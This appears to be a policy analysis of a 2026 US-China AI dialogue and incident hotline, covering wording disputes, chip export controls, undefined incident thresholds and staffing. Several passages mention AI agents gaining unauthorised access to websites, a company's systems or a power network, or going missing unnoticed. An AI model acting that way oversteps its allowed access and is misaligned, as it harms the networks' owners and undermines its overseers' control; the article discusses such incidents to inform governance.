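| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

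Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. But China did not use the term in its own text. If relations worsened, a government that wanted to stay silent could claim that its model was not superintelligent and so had not caused an "SI incident".

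The two governments also described the scope of the talks differently. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put more emphasis on limits, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

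The two militaries separately agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI agent got into a military network, officials might have to decide which of the two arrangements applied.

### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would do much more than a hotline because it could continue in years without an incident. But China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention these exchanges.

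Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

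If China confirmed this, the 2024 understanding would extend from nuclear weapons to other military action. Xi's published remarks were about AI in general and did not mention military operations. Bessent did not define a "major" operation or say how much a person would have to do, so an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds would technically be involved.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. In September he had been reluctant to add any, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. When NBC asked him what minimal safeguards would involve, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump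 a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The Korean newspaper had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might be the leaders' meeting. If so, Trump and Xi kept the promise by discussing AI in Shenzhen. But accounts of the summit do not mention a session at which officials compared tests or agreed on procedures, and the leaders are unlikely to have done so themselves in about an hour.

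The incident channel does not seem to have been working by then either. Bessent said in his speech that the two countries were still establishing it (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A week later, there was no public information on who would staff it or what either government should do after receiving an alert.

### Chip controls and the trade truce

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips. The rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Bessent's department helped draft the latest curbs. Bessent,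 who was leading the AI talks for the United States, was therefore partly responsible for one of China's main grievances.

The American position may be consistent. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Gan's model of a pause gives this approach some support, since a follower with less computing power needs longer to catch up.

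The restrictions also work against any later agreement, because they reduce what China gains from cooperating and encourage it to make its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was building up its own industry. Trump similarly said that if America refused to sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Inspectors could not use American sales records to count chips made in China, so restrictions that lengthen the response window now might make monitoring harder later.

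Export controls had already taken over much of the conversation in Geneva in 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how these controls relate to the new dialogue among the questions the governments still have to settle. China did not cancel the Shenzhen talks over the November rules, and its own account included a pledge of closer cooperation on AI. But China had a strong reason to be friendly, because it hoped Trump would restrain the officials who wanted tighter controls.

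Several events would soon test that friendliness. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December. The wider trade truce, which the two governments had already extended by two months, was due to end on 10 January 2027. A new Congress would take office that month, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expected Democrats to press for stricter chip controls.

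Holding AI talks within trade talks helped get them started, since senior officials were already meeting. The link also means a dispute over minerals or tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

### What each side has to do

The September and November announcements contain few duties that a government could clearly break.

| Announcement | What a breach would look like | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|
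| AI dialogue | A government stops attending | Yes, if the meetings are public |
| Incident channel | A government conceals an incident | Only if the two sides define an incident |
| Human involvement in major military operations | A military lets AI launch one alone | Probably not, since the evidence would be secret |
| Joint guardrails | Nothing yet, as they have no published content | No |

The published terms don't provide for inspections or require either government to report how it is keeping its promises. These arrangements could help in an emergency, but they don't give either country evidence that the other is developing AI safely.

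The most urgent gap is the lack of a threshold for reporting an incident. VOA asked American specialists what the threshold might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

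Triolo's trigger would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, but not the one in Australia, which is outside both countries. Chan's trigger would probably cover neither, and it would let officials use the channel only once the harm was serious. A channel designed after the incidents of 2026 might therefore carry no warning if they happened again.

Governments also need to find out about incidents before they can report them. Triolo said each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary, and the order is mainly about testing for cyber capabilities.

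Late reporting by a company could make the channel itself dangerous. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe the United States would report 90 percent of accidents within a day, and would falsely describe 10 percent of attacks as accidents. They should then think an accident is 90 percent likely if an alert arrives that day, and an attack is 90 percent likely if none does. But American officials might be silent only because the company had not noticed its agent was missing.

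If the Chinese officials expected the United States to report only 30 percent of accidents within a day, silence would raise their estimate of the probability of an attack to just 56 percent. When a channel usually works well, an alert therefore calms both sides, but an honest delay looks more threatening. The governments could reduce this risk by letting either side ask a question through the channel and agreeing how long the other has to investigate before it must answer.

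### Who was in the room

The institutions governments had built for AI safety had little visible role in this response. The dialogue grew out of trade consultations, and none of the three officials named as taking part in New York came from a body that tests models. The new arrangements were bilateral, so they did not depend on the AI summits or the UN's scientific panel. China was not a founding member of the international network of testing institutes, so the network was not an obvious place for these talks.

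Asia Society calls the resulting problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, few people have both the expertise to test advanced models and the power to make decisions about them. CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but it works with companies by voluntary agreement and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results.

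Several other American agencies have part of what a dialogue would need. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The analysis suggests that the two countries might find biological, radiological and nuclear risks easier to discuss than cyberattacks, since neither wants such weapons to spread. The Treasury leads the talks but has few staff working on AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director had sought a leading role in overseeing advanced models, but Trump replaced its director after a series of technical outages.

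Responsibility for AI is just as scattered in China. The ministries for foreign affairs, industry, science and state security all have an interest in it, as do the internet regulator and the armed forces, but no agency is clearly in charge of assessing the most dangerous models. American testers may therefore have no obvious counterpart.

Accounts of the failure in 2024 differ on how much staffing mattered. The Asia Society's analysis says the Geneva channel collapsed after the American election mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it, and no technical agency had a stake in continuing it. Brookings instead describes the American team as technical experts who met with Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Sullivan's simpler explanation is that the new administration did not want the dialogue. Permanent technical staff might have maintained informal contacts,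 but they could not have held official talks against the president's wishes.

### Room to grow

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a strong reason to keep racing. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, also doubted that summits would change the American decision to compete.

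Melanie Sisson of Brookings was more hopeful. She did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be built on later. Some Chinese scholars have similarly limited aims. The newsletter aisafetychina summarises a Tsinghua scholar who considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow work where the two countries' interests overlap, such as comparing safety tests, agreeing on terms and running joint exercises for AI emergencies. She also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

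These views are compatible, because most of the work the optimists suggest would not slow either country's AI programme. The governments could define an incident, test the channel every month and practise responding to a false alarm while continuing to compete over chips. McGuire's argument is stronger against inspections or limits on development, because those would affect which country leads. Cooperation on the smaller tasks could give technical staff on both sides some experience of working together, but it would not show that the larger tasks were achievable.

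Even the smaller tasks depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump assured Xi their countries would stay free of trouble while both men held power. Neither government has presented the AI arrangements as a treaty, and the published texts have no notice period. Trump had about two years left in office, and his successor could end American participation without an announcement by not scheduling the next meeting.
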